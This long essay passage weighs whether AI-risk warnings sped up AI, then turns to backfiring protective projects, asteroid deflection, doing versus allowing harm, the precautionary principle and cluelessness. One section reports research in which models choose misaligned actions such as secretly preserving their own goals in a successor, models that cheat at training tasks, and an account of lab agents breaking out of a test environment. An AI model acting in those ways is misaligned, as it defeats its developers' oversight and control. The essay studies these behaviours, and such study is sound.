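People in the AI industry tell a similar story about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who has argued since the 2000s that AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone unless researchers first learned how to control its goals. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the London company DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

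Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, gives the background. Yudkowsky's institute ran a conference called the Singularity Summit with money from Thiel, who now warns about people who worry about AI. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through Yudkowsky, and Thiel became one of their first investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed Elon Musk. Altman, who had read Yudkowsky and others on the danger, wrote to Musk in May 2015 that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman and Musk launched OpenAI that December. About five years later, several of its staff left over disagreements about safety and other matters and founded Anthropic.

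Altman's account is good evidence of his own motives but much weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise. He was also teasing an opponent. In a follow-up, he wrote that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding up AI, which makes sense only if speeding it up was good. Yudkowsky thinks it was bad, and has said that OpenAI's launch destroyed a budding spirit of cooperation among researchers.

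Those who think the warnings did harm can point out that few people would fund AGI in 2010, so one willing investor made a large difference. OpenAI later attracted talented staff partly by promising to make AI safe, and its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed Google and others into a commercial race.

The reply is that others would have built much the same systems. Academics in Toronto started the current boom in 2012 with a breakthrough in image recognition, using chips designed for video games. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Neither group needed Yudkowsky to tell them that AI would be powerful. On this view, the warnings mainly changed who was in charge, and without them the leading firms would have employed fewer people who took the danger seriously.

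Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT, but had not made it widely available. This gives some support to each side. A rival did have the technology, as the defenders say, but was holding it back until OpenAI's release pressured it to follow.

To settle the argument, someone would have to estimate at least three quantities. Let m be the number of months by which the warnings brought dangerous AI forward, r the risk added by losing one month of preparation, and s the reduction in risk from the safety research and careful staff that the warnings produced. Then

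change in risk ≈ m × r − s

If s is 3 percentage points, the results for some invented values of m and r are as follows:

| Months brought forward | Change if each month adds 0.1 points | Change if each month adds 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2.4 points | −1.2 points |
| 12 | −1.8 points | +0.6 points |
| 36 | +0.6 points | +7.8 points |

Nobody knows any of the three quantities well, and they aren't independent. A month of delay matters more when many safety researchers can use it, so safety research raises r as well as s. A month of delay in 2012, when there were few capable systems to study, was probably less useful than one would be today. Altman has argued that starting early makes progress more gradual and therefore safer. If so, r could even be negative. Some work can both reduce the risk and add to it. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about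 safety, published a way to train AI using people's judgments of its behaviour. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT.

I think the history shows that AI was coming anyway, but the warnings could still have brought it forward by a year or two. The table shows that this could be enough to change the sign of the effect. The evidence that they brought it forward by *several* years is thin, because many people with other motives were already working on it.

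### Laboratories that ask to be slowed

By late 2026 the companies that had grown out of these fears were asking for help to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Then, on 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading laboratories "must slow the pace", and Altman and Musk agreed.

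Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). President Trump also dismissed the idea, and on the same day a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026).

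By Biggs's test, Bessent was describing a fact if China would carry on whatever the Americans did. But if each government would slow down once it expected the other to, "they won't stop" comes true because both sides believe it, as with Merton's two countries. There is some evidence for Bessent's version. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong in December that "Development is paramount".

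But Gao was answering a call from American companies, and many in China suspect their motives. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, treats the call as an attempt to keep American firms dominant, and notes that the same firms were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. A country may refuse to slow down at a competitor's request but still accept limits that bind both sides and that each can check. The refusals so far are therefore weak evidence about whether China would accept such limits.

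The laboratories' warnings may also strengthen the case for racing. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". If campaigners convince officials that a technology could overpower all of humanity, the officials may decide to slow it down, but they may equally decide to get it before anyone else does, as American officials did with the atomic bomb.

The laboratories justify continuing with the argument Altman made in 2015, that somebody less careful would do it instead. This was easier to defend when each company could point to rivals who dismissed the danger. If the four biggest laboratories all want to slow down, then each is partly racing against others who say they would rather not race. They can act without waiting for governments. OpenAI, for example, paused parts of its development after its agents broke out of a test environment. But critics doubt the laboratories'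 sincerity. In a post on X that Axios reported, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

### Warnings as training data

Warnings about AI could also come true more directly, by becoming training data. Before developers train a language model to behave as an assistant, they train it on a large collection of text, much of it from the internet. This text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI might deceive its makers. A model might learn from these how AIs behave, and behave that way when told it is an AI.

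In most of the cases so far, nobody could rerun history with different beliefs. Researchers can come close with language models by training several copies on text that differs only in its discussion of AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

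The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. For example, a model might have to choose between designing a successor that follows its developers' goals and designing one that secretly preserves the model's own. The misaligned action was always one that would help an AI with almost any goal. One set of questions used scenarios that the added documents covered, and a second set tested whether the effect carried over to scenarios they didn't cover.

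| Text used in training | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones. Text about misaligned AI raised the rate by 6 points on familiar scenarios and not at all on new ones. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the 6 points may be chance variation. Removing AI discussion lowered the rate more clearly, but the filter took out nearly all such discussion, from film villains to neutral news, so the result can't show how much of the drop came from removing warnings.

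Further training weakened the effects but did not remove them. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same training as assistants, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the familiar scenarios, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model that had read about *misaligned* AI chose it less often than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But some of the harm persisted when they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training.

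The models chose between two written answers, which is very different from sabotaging a real project, and they were too weak for realistic tests of sabotage. The researchers also left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use heavily, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Text about aligned AI did not prevent emergent misalignment, a separate problem in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

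Related work suggests that the right text can also help with that problem. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers on models that had learned to cheat at their training tasks and had become misaligned more widely. Documents that broke the link between cheating and being a bad AI removed the wider misalignment. This supports the idea that models pick up a character from their training text, but the experiment wasn't a repeat of the one by Tice and colleagues.

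These results are a poor reason for people to stop writing about the dangers of AI. The measured harm from bad examples was small and may disappear with further training, while a warning that persuades a developer to fix a real flaw could do much more good. Developers can also reduce the harm without silencing anyone, since adding good examples worked better than filtering, and still worked when researchers added them in the last 1% of the initial training. Adding them lowered average scores on tests of ability by 2 to 4 points. Hubinger has suggested that the problem could get worse when models begin to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because existing text about such AIs is much more negative. Experiments on small models can't test this, so the effect on the systems people worry about most may be larger than the 6 points measured.

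## Weighing expected benefit against self-caused harm

Someone who has estimated how likely a project is to backfire still needs to know how likely is too likely. Suppose the project lowers the risk of a catastrophe by b if it works and raises it by h if it backfires, and that it backfires with probability p. The expected change in the risk is

p × h − (1 − p) × b

The project lowers the expected risk if this is negative, which happens when

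p < b / (b + h)

The fraction on the right is the break-even backfire probability. Here are some values for a project that cuts the risk by 2 percentage points when it works:

| Rise in risk if the project backfires | Break-even backfire probability |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 67% |
| 2 points | 50% |
| 4 points | 33% |
| 10 points | 17% |
| 50 points | 4% |

If a backfire would add only 1 point, the decision is the same whether its probability is 10% or 40%. If it would add 50 points, the project is worth doing only if the planner is more than 96% sure that it won't backfire. Two people arguing about how likely a backfire is may therefore really disagree about how bad it would be.

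In the formula, h is the average size of a backfire, which can be much larger than the typical size if a few backfires are very harmful. With a benefit of 2 points, the limit is 67% if every backfire adds 1 point. If one backfire in 20 adds 50 points instead, the average rises to 3.45 and the limit drops to 37%. The estimate of b is probably too high if the project was chosen because that estimate was high. If the real benefit is 1 point instead of 2, and a backfire adds 4, the limit falls from 33% to 20%.

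Many projects neither work nor backfire. If a project works with probability w and backfires with probability q, it lowers the expected risk when

q / w < b / h

so the old limit applies only to the cases in which the project has some effect. With b at 2 and h at 10, a project that has a 70% chance of doing nothing must have less than a 5% chance of backfiring, not 17%. The same inequality is useful for whole classes of project. Welsh and Rocque's count of crime-prevention results had 232 clear improvements and 22 clear harms, so the average harm would have to be more than ten times as large as the average improvement for the programmes to increase crime overall.

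Benefit and harm can also depend on the same unknown. Suppose a rival state is equally likely to be calm or nervous. If it is calm, a defensive project has a 5% chance of backfiring, and a backfire adds 2 points to the risk of war. If it is nervous, the chance is 35% and a backfire adds 18 points. Whenever the project doesn't backfire, it cuts the risk by 3 points. A planner who works with the averages, a 20% chance of adding 10 points, will expect the project to lower the risk by 0.4 points. But the large backfires happen in just the circumstances where backfires are common:

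expected harm = 0.5 × (0.05 × 2 + 0.35 × 18) = 3.2 points

The expected benefit is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points and the expected harm is 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 points, so the project raises the risk by 0.8 points. The break-even rule gives the right answer if h is the average size of the backfires that occur, which is 16 points here. The limit on the chance of a backfire is then 16%, and the project exceeds it at 20%.

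Some unknowns, such as how well ferret-adapted flu viruses spread among people, raise or lower the benefit and the harm together. If both change by the same factor, the limit stays the same. Other unknowns affect only one of the two. For example, if no asteroid is on its way to Earth, equipment for deflecting asteroids has no benefit, but somebody could still misuse it.

When the harm is irreversible, passing the break-even test is not enough to justify starting now. Take a project with a 30% chance of backfiring, a benefit of 2 points and a harm of 4. Starting today lowers the expected risk by 0.2 points. Suppose that a year of tests would reveal whether the project is going to backfire, and that the delay would cost a tenth of the benefit. Waiting, and then going ahead only if the tests are favourable, lowers the expected risk by 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26 points. If the planner could instead start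 today and stop a backfire after a tenth of the damage, that would be worth 1.28 points, so there would be no reason to wait. The value of waiting comes from being unable to undo the harm. (The catastrophe could also strike during the year of tests, and that can't be undone either.)

### Pushing asteroids the wrong way

The astronomer Carl Sagan liked to tell a story about Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily. As *Skeptic* retells it, the citizens drained a marsh to improve public health, but the marsh had been protecting the city, and their enemies then wiped them out. Sagan thought asteroid defence could also backfire. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) opposed plans to develop nuclear explosives for deflecting asteroids. These plans were popular with parts of the American defence establishment as its budgets shrank after the Cold War.

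Their estimate of the natural danger is fairly solid, since it comes from counts of asteroids and of craters on the Earth and Moon. An asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. Impacts that large happen once every few hundred thousand years on average, so the chance of one in the next century is about one in 5,000. If 1.5 billion people die every 500,000 years, the average toll is 3,000 a year, compared with about 3 million a year from tobacco when they wrote.

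To deflect an asteroid headed for the Earth, engineers would set off several nuclear explosions just above its surface and check its path after each one. Anyone who could do that could also push a harmless asteroid into the Earth. Sagan and Ostro admitted that this is harder, but not by orders of magnitude. Among the hundred or so large asteroids then known, only about one a century would pass close enough for an attacker to use as a weapon. They named a candidate, 1991 OA, which explosions totalling about 60 megatons could send into the Earth in 2070. But astronomers expected to find some 2,000 large asteroids, and the full catalogue, meant to warn of natural impacts, would give an attacker a suitable one every five years or so.

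They gave no number for the probability of misuse, calling it "unknown but probably much higher" than that of a natural impact. As an example, they cited Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what the German people needed to survive and would hardly have been stopped by a threat of retaliation. They also worried about religious fanatics and careless technicians, and doubted that any international control would be reliable enough.

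Under the break-even rule, they needed to establish only a small added risk. Even a perfect defence can remove only the natural risk, which is one in 5,000 per century. If a deliberate impact would do as much damage as a natural one, the defence does more harm than good once it adds more than one in 5,000 per century, or about one in 500,000 a year, to the chance of a deliberate impact.

Sagan and Ostro also argued that people lose almost nothing by waiting. A survey would probably find a threatening asteroid decades or centuries before it hit, leaving time to build whatever was needed. If only one dangerous impact in 20 came with too little warning for that, building the defence in advance would remove a risk of just one in 100,000 per century, and a correspondingly small chance of misuse would cancel the benefit. The exception is comets from far beyond the planets, which may account for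 up to a quarter of the danger and give only a few months' warning. They thought that a defence against those comets was beyond the world's means and would bring even worse risks.

*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, is the fullest reply. ("SSSB" stands for small solar system body, such as an asteroid or comet.) It traces the worry to a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox, and argues that asteroids make bad weapons. Almost any push will make an asteroid miss Earth, which is all a defender needs, while an attacker has to steer it into a small target. According to a RAND study it quotes, an attack would take at least months, so the victims could see the asteroid coming and deflect it. The quarrel behind the attack might also be over before the asteroid arrived. Governments usually want to capture territory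 or win concessions, and a global disaster wouldn't help them do either. Groups that do want to kill everyone could find cheaper means, such as contagious biological weapons.

The last point matters most, because the effect of the technology depends on what its misusers would do without it. A tyrant who would otherwise have released a plague adds nothing to the total risk by choosing an asteroid. The points about military usefulness are weaker, as *Assessing the Risks* partly concedes, because the Soviet Union spent heavily on biological weapons of doubtful military value. Sagan and Ostro also worried about irrational people, who might want the weapon even if a rational general wouldn't. Still, such an attack would require a ruler who had a space programme and nuclear weapons, wanted to destroy civilisation, preferred this method to quicker ones and met no resistance for months. One in 5,000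 per century seems too high for that combination in the near future, though it is hard to be confident that the probability is as low as one in 100,000.

*Why making asteroid deflection tech might be bad* summarises a 1998 paper in which Ostro and Sagan suggested that the dilemma might explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. Civilisations that never learn to deflect asteroids would eventually die in a natural impact, and the rest would eventually destroy themselves with the technology. This explanation needs a much stronger assumption than the policy argument does, namely that misuse is almost inevitable wherever the technology exists.

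Since 1994 astronomers have tracked the vast majority of the large, dangerous asteroids, so a defence against them would now remove less natural risk. Smaller asteroids are a better reason to develop a defence. Sagan and Ostro estimated that an object 200 metres across, which might affect the climate worldwide, hits Earth every 10,000 years, a probability of about 1% per century. An attacker could also do less damage with a method that can move only objects of that size. The case against a standing fleet of nuclear-armed rockets is therefore much stronger than the case against tests like the one in 2022, when NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid.

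### Causing harm and allowing it

The break-even rule gives the same weight to a death that the project causes and a death that it fails to prevent. Many people would reject that. In a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide, but the only route is a narrow path, and someone on it can't get out of the way. Most people think the driver must not run over that person, even though five people will die instead of one.

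Two principles are at work in this case. One is that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, so killing the one is worse than letting the five drown. But the driver would also be actively *saving* five people, so there has to be a second principle, which is that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. A planner can include both by counting each unit of harm the project causes k times. The limit becomes

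p < b / (b + k × h)

With b at 2 points, the limits are as follows:

| Weight on harm caused | Limit if a backfire adds 1 point | Limit if a backfire adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 17% |
| 3 | 40% | 6% |
| 10 | 17% | 2% |

A weight of three on self-caused harm would rule out many projects that pass the ordinary test, but would still permit many others. Only an infinite weight would rule out every project that has any chance of backfiring.

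Philosophers disagree about whether k should be above 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thinks that Smith and Jones behave equally badly, and concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Warren Quinn replies that the distinction is about what can *justify* an act, not about how much to blame someone for an unjustified one. Police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your home, but an unjustified break-in by police is at least as bad as one by a citizen. Smith and Jones have no justification, so we can't tell from their cases how much justification killing or letting die needs. Quinn's reply fits protective projects well,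 since their planners have a justification and want to know whether it is good enough.

It isn't always clear which backfires count as harm that the project causes. An escaped virus surely does. If a project provokes a rival into starting a war, the rival's decision comes between the project and the harm, and Quinn and others have suggested that the strict rule against causing harm may not cover such cases. MacAskill and Mogensen disagree in *The Paralysis Argument* (2019). They imagine an arms dealer whose customer, a dictator, will use the weapons to murder civilians and would otherwise buy them from somebody else. The dealer should refuse to sell, which is hard to explain unless people can do harm through the choices of others.

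A related question is what people owe once their project has started to go wrong. In one example, someone who poisoned a teapot this morning now has time either to warn the victim or to save five strangers from drowning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Nathan Hanna's argument that the poisoner must warn the victim, although normally one should save the five. But the poisoner may not run over an innocent person on the way to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. By analogy, a laboratory that has let a virus out has a stronger duty than other laboratories to contain it, but that duty doesn't entitle it to impose new dangers on bystanders.

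### The paralysis argument

If harm counts for more than benefit, it may be wrong to do almost anything. MacAskill and Mogensen begin with the example of a drive to the supermarket. The drive slightly delays other motorists, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, who affects other people's lives and the timing of other conceptions. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 involve deaths. That means about one fatal accident that wouldn't otherwise have happened for every hundred motorists who exist because of the drive. The drive will also prevent accidents, by replacing drivers who would have caused them.

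Suppose that a drive to buy milk eventually causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others. If the deaths are weighted equally, they cancel out. But if a death caused counts for even 1% more than a death prevented, the drive is as bad as ten deaths, which getting the milk can't outweigh. People would also die if the driver stayed at home, but the driver would only be allowing those deaths. They conclude that anyone who accepts the two principles should do as little as possible. They regard this as absurd and offer it as a reason to doubt the principles.

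They compare ordinary life to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves somebody's life, a high roll kills somebody, and whoever rolls gets a dollar. Most people who accept the two principles would refuse to roll.

James Lenman argued that people can ignore consequences they could never foresee. But low probability alone doesn't make an effect unforeseeable. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that if a button's chance of killing one person is just small enough to ignore, anyone about to press it should reconsider on learning that it has the same chance of killing a million. They also reject the idea that a long and obscure chain of causes excuses the person who starts it. If pressing a button on a box of unknown machinery will result in someone's death, whoever presses it kills that person, however complicated the machinery is.

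Another way to avoid paralysis is to give extra weight only to harm that people intend or use as a means to their goal. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits this suggestion to David O'Brien. Nobody intends the accidents that result from buying milk, so paralysis doesn't follow. But Foot's driver doesn't intend to kill the person on the path either, so the suggestion doesn't explain why running that person over is wrong. It would also give no extra weight to accidents in protective projects, since nobody intends those either.

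*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* objects that the argument depends on how much more harm counts than benefit, and on how common each is. If people's lives do much more good than harm, an act that changes who is born might cause three benefits for every harm, and would then be permitted even if harms counted twice as much as benefits. The essay adds that the argument would forbid having children for the same reason it forbids driving, although few people who believe in strict rules against causing harm think it is wrong to have children. This suggests that the argument contains a mistake, but doesn't show which step is wrong.

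In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) proposes that causing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when the act, judged in advance, raises nobody's risk of suffering harm. Driving to the shop will indirectly kill people in the distant future, but in advance it is as likely to save any given person as to kill them. An act that might kill someone who was otherwise not at risk would not meet this condition, because it would raise that person's risk.

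On this view, a project that lowers everybody's total risk, counting the risk of its own accidents, only needs to pass the ordinary break-even test. If a laboratory lowers the world's risk but raises its neighbours' risk, the harm to the neighbours gets the extra weight. MacAskill and Mogensen had considered a similar reply and rejected it because of a case from Frances Kamm. A town could buy an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever this saves a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in the town is safer with the ambulance, yet buying it seems wrong. But people accept vaccines that occasionally kill a healthy person, on much the same reasoning. Perhaps the ambulance is disturbing because it picks out a particular victim at the moment it kills, which neither a vaccine nor a trip to the supermarket does.

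MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution. The unforeseeable effects of buying milk outweigh the benefit of the milk, but they needn't outweigh the benefit of an act aimed at the distant future, such as work to prevent a pandemic that could cause human extinction. People could then act, provided that they devoted their whole lives to improving the long-term future, so protective projects would be almost the only things anyone is allowed to do. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* replies that this solution fails even for protective projects. A project that makes a long human future more likely will be partly responsible for everything that happens in that future, including an enormous number of harms. If those harms get extra weight, preventing extinction is worse than buying milk. A planner who gives extra weight to harm therefore has to limit that weight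 to some harms, as Unruh does, or it will count against the projects it was meant to make safer.

### Precautions that need precautions

Governments often follow the precautionary principle, which also puts possible harm first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the two best-known versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 goes further, calling for precautions even where science hasn't fully established cause and effect and putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a potentially harmful activity.

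A protective project is itself a precaution, so the precautionary principle applies to it too. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes the standard objection to the principle as a dilemma. A weak version, like Rio's, is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions. A strong version requires precautions against every scientifically plausible and serious hazard, and since precautions have hazards of their own, it often forbids what it requires. In the asteroid case, the strong version requires a defence because an asteroid might hit the Earth, but forbids that defence because somebody might misuse it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known advocate of this objection, thinks people overlook the contradiction because they tend to concentrate on one danger at a time.

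The philosopher Neil Manson showed that the trouble is worst when the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require action. He compared this requirement to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly loss. The usual objection to the wager is that a different god might punish the believers. Similarly, for any catastrophe that an activity might cause, someone can imagine one that banning it might cause.

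Ignoring dangers below some fixed level of evidence doesn't always remove the contradiction. Steel points out that it returns whenever the evidence of danger exceeds that level for both the activity and the precaution. Per Sandin suggested judging a precaution only by the danger it is meant to prevent, so that giving antibiotics before surgery counts as cautious because it prevents infection, even if it helps resistant bacteria spread. Steel objects that nobody has given a good reason to ignore the resistant bacteria. Other writers appeal to the idea that causing harm is worse than allowing it. This doesn't remove the contradiction either, because a government that imposes a regulation causes any harm the regulation does.

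Decision theorists have tried to make the principle precise, but their rules can disagree about a protective project. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and nobody knows why. Adding an iron compound might save it, but would harm land animals that drink the water. One group of scientists thinks that the iron will save the lake, another that the lake will recover by itself, and a third that it will die whatever anyone does. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the outcomes are:

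| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers by itself | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

One rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is doing nothing, whose worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. A second rule, minimax regret, is to compare each option with the best choice in hindsight and pick the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall. Adding iron could turn out 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than adding iron, so the choice under this rule is to add iron. Hansson thinks maximin is the truly precautionary rule, and others have defended minimax regret. Neither rule takes into account how likely each group of scientists is to be right. By the break-even rule, adding iron gains 7 if it saves the lake and loses 5 if it doesn't,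 so it is worth doing if the chance that it won't save the lake is below 7 / (7 + 5), or 58%.

Steel thinks that the precautionary principle can be rescued by developing the idea of proportionality, that a precaution should match the threat. His account requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also count against it. If "any plausible route to catastrophe" is enough to justify building an asteroid defence, it is also enough to forbid one, because somebody might misuse it, so that standard can't support the project. A stricter standard, such as the discovery of an asteroid on course for the Earth, would allow a mission to deflect it, because the evidence that somebody would misuse the mission would be much weaker than the evidence of the impact. Sagan and Ostro recommended a similar policy of searching now and building a defence only when astronomers find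 a threat.

The requirement removes the contradiction and stops advocates from demanding strong evidence of their project's dangers while accepting weak evidence of the danger it is meant to prevent. But applying the same standard to both can still increase the total risk. A strict standard of evidence is easier to meet for dangers that have a track record, and the misuse of a new technology has none until it happens. Suppose a project removes a well-documented risk of one in 5,000 but creates a poorly documented one that is really one in 1,000. If the same standard applied to both risks and was strict enough to exclude the second, the project would be approved and the total risk would rise.

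John Graham and Jonathan Wiener took a more direct approach in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, in which they asked policymakers to compare the danger that a measure targets with the dangers it creates. They sorted the results by whether the new danger is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people:

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of danger | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
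| Different kind of danger | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

A flu experiment that might start a pandemic is an offset, since it threatens everybody with the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent. The planner can subtract one risk from the other, as the break-even rule does. The American atomic bomb was in part a transfer, because the people it killed were in Japan. Subtraction still gives the change in expected deaths, but the project endangers people other than those it protects, so the objection to causing harm is stronger. When the kind of danger changes too, as with a dying lake and poisoned animals, the planner also has to decide how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of the other.

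The comparison should include good side effects. Chisholm and Clarke, who defend the minimax regret rule, recommend "dual purpose" precautions, such as measures against climate change that also reduce local environmental problems. Similarly, telling doctors to stock more antiviral drugs helps patients in ordinary flu seasons even if no pandemic comes. Such a measure can be worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of preventing the catastrophe, and it usually has fewer ways to cause one.

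## Whether the direction of the effect can be known

To apply the break-even rule, a planner needs an estimate of the chance that a project will backfire, and for a large project there may be no good way to get one. A nuclear early-warning system might deter a surprise attack or start a war through a false alarm. It might calm a rival or frighten it, and it will influence how other governments arm themselves for decades. If nobody can add up these poorly understood effects, the planner can't tell whether the system raises or lowers the risk of war. This is harder to act on than the claim that such projects usually backfire, which would be a reason to stop, because it gives the planner no reason either to stop or to continue.

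Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for having no adequate grounds to judge whether an act's total effect is good or bad.

### Unknown effects that balance out

In 2000, James Lenman used cluelessness to argue against consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* breaks the argument into steps. Acts that change who is born have enormous consequences that nobody can trace. Many important acts change who is born directly, and many trivial ones, such as driving to buy milk, do so indirectly. The foreseeable consequences are therefore a tiny fraction of the total, and a theory that judges acts by their consequences can't guide anyone.

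Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts that nobody knows which acts will turn out best. Distant effects don't always fade away, although some philosophers have hoped they would. A child who exists because somebody stopped to help an old lady across the road will do far more good or harm than the help did. The effects won't cancel out either. Suppose a good deed has 10,000 later effects, each as large as the deed itself and equally likely to be good or bad. Their total will typically be about 80 times the size of the deed, in one direction or the other, and the chance that the deed does more good than harm overall is only 50.4%.

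However, these unknown effects add nothing to the *expected* value of helping the old lady or of walking past her. Either choice might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely to do so than the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and concludes that it is therefore harmless.

Ord and colleagues use the same reasoning to answer the objection that their argument-failure formula would rule out even dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But since there is no plausible way for it to do so, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses balance.

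Both replies rely on the principle of indifference, which gives two possibilities the same probability when the evidence favours neither. Lenman rejects the principle, as many philosophers do, because it can give contradictory answers. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, you could put the chance that it is red at 1/2 (red or not red) or at 1/10 (one of ten colours). Greaves answers that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Medical statisticians rely on some form of it whenever they start from a neutral assumption about a treatment, and few people would reject all their results. The principle also seems safe to apply to the pencil, because for every story in which dropping it ends the world, there is an equally plausible one in which holding on to it does.

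### Specific reasons on both sides

Growing a dangerous flu virus is different from dropping a pencil, because people know how it could cause a pandemic and how it could help prevent one. A virus can't escape from a laboratory that never grew it, so doing nothing carries no matching risk. Doing nothing also offers no matching benefits, and the risk and benefits of growing the virus aren't necessarily equal.

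Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects would tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out bednets. The standard estimate of its value counts the young children it saves. But those children may later have children, and parents may choose to have fewer children when fewer die. People disagree about whether the world would be better with a larger population. Foreign money for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. The arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation aren't symmetrical, and no plausible principle requires assigning a 50% probability to each side whenever a debate is inconclusive.

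*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. The distinction is blurred, since an ingenious person could find a specific reason for or against almost anything. Greaves points out that choosing a job and deciding whether to have children are complex cases too, yet most people make these choices without much anguish. Philanthropists who feel paralysed may be overreacting, or their unease may have another source.

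Lenman and Greaves ask about all of an act's consequences for the rest of time. Whether a project lowers the risk of one catastrophe over the next few decades is a much narrower question. A planner can be confident that a vaccine will reduce flu deaths without knowing whether a larger population is good. But the narrower question can also be complex, as it is for early warning.

### A range instead of a number

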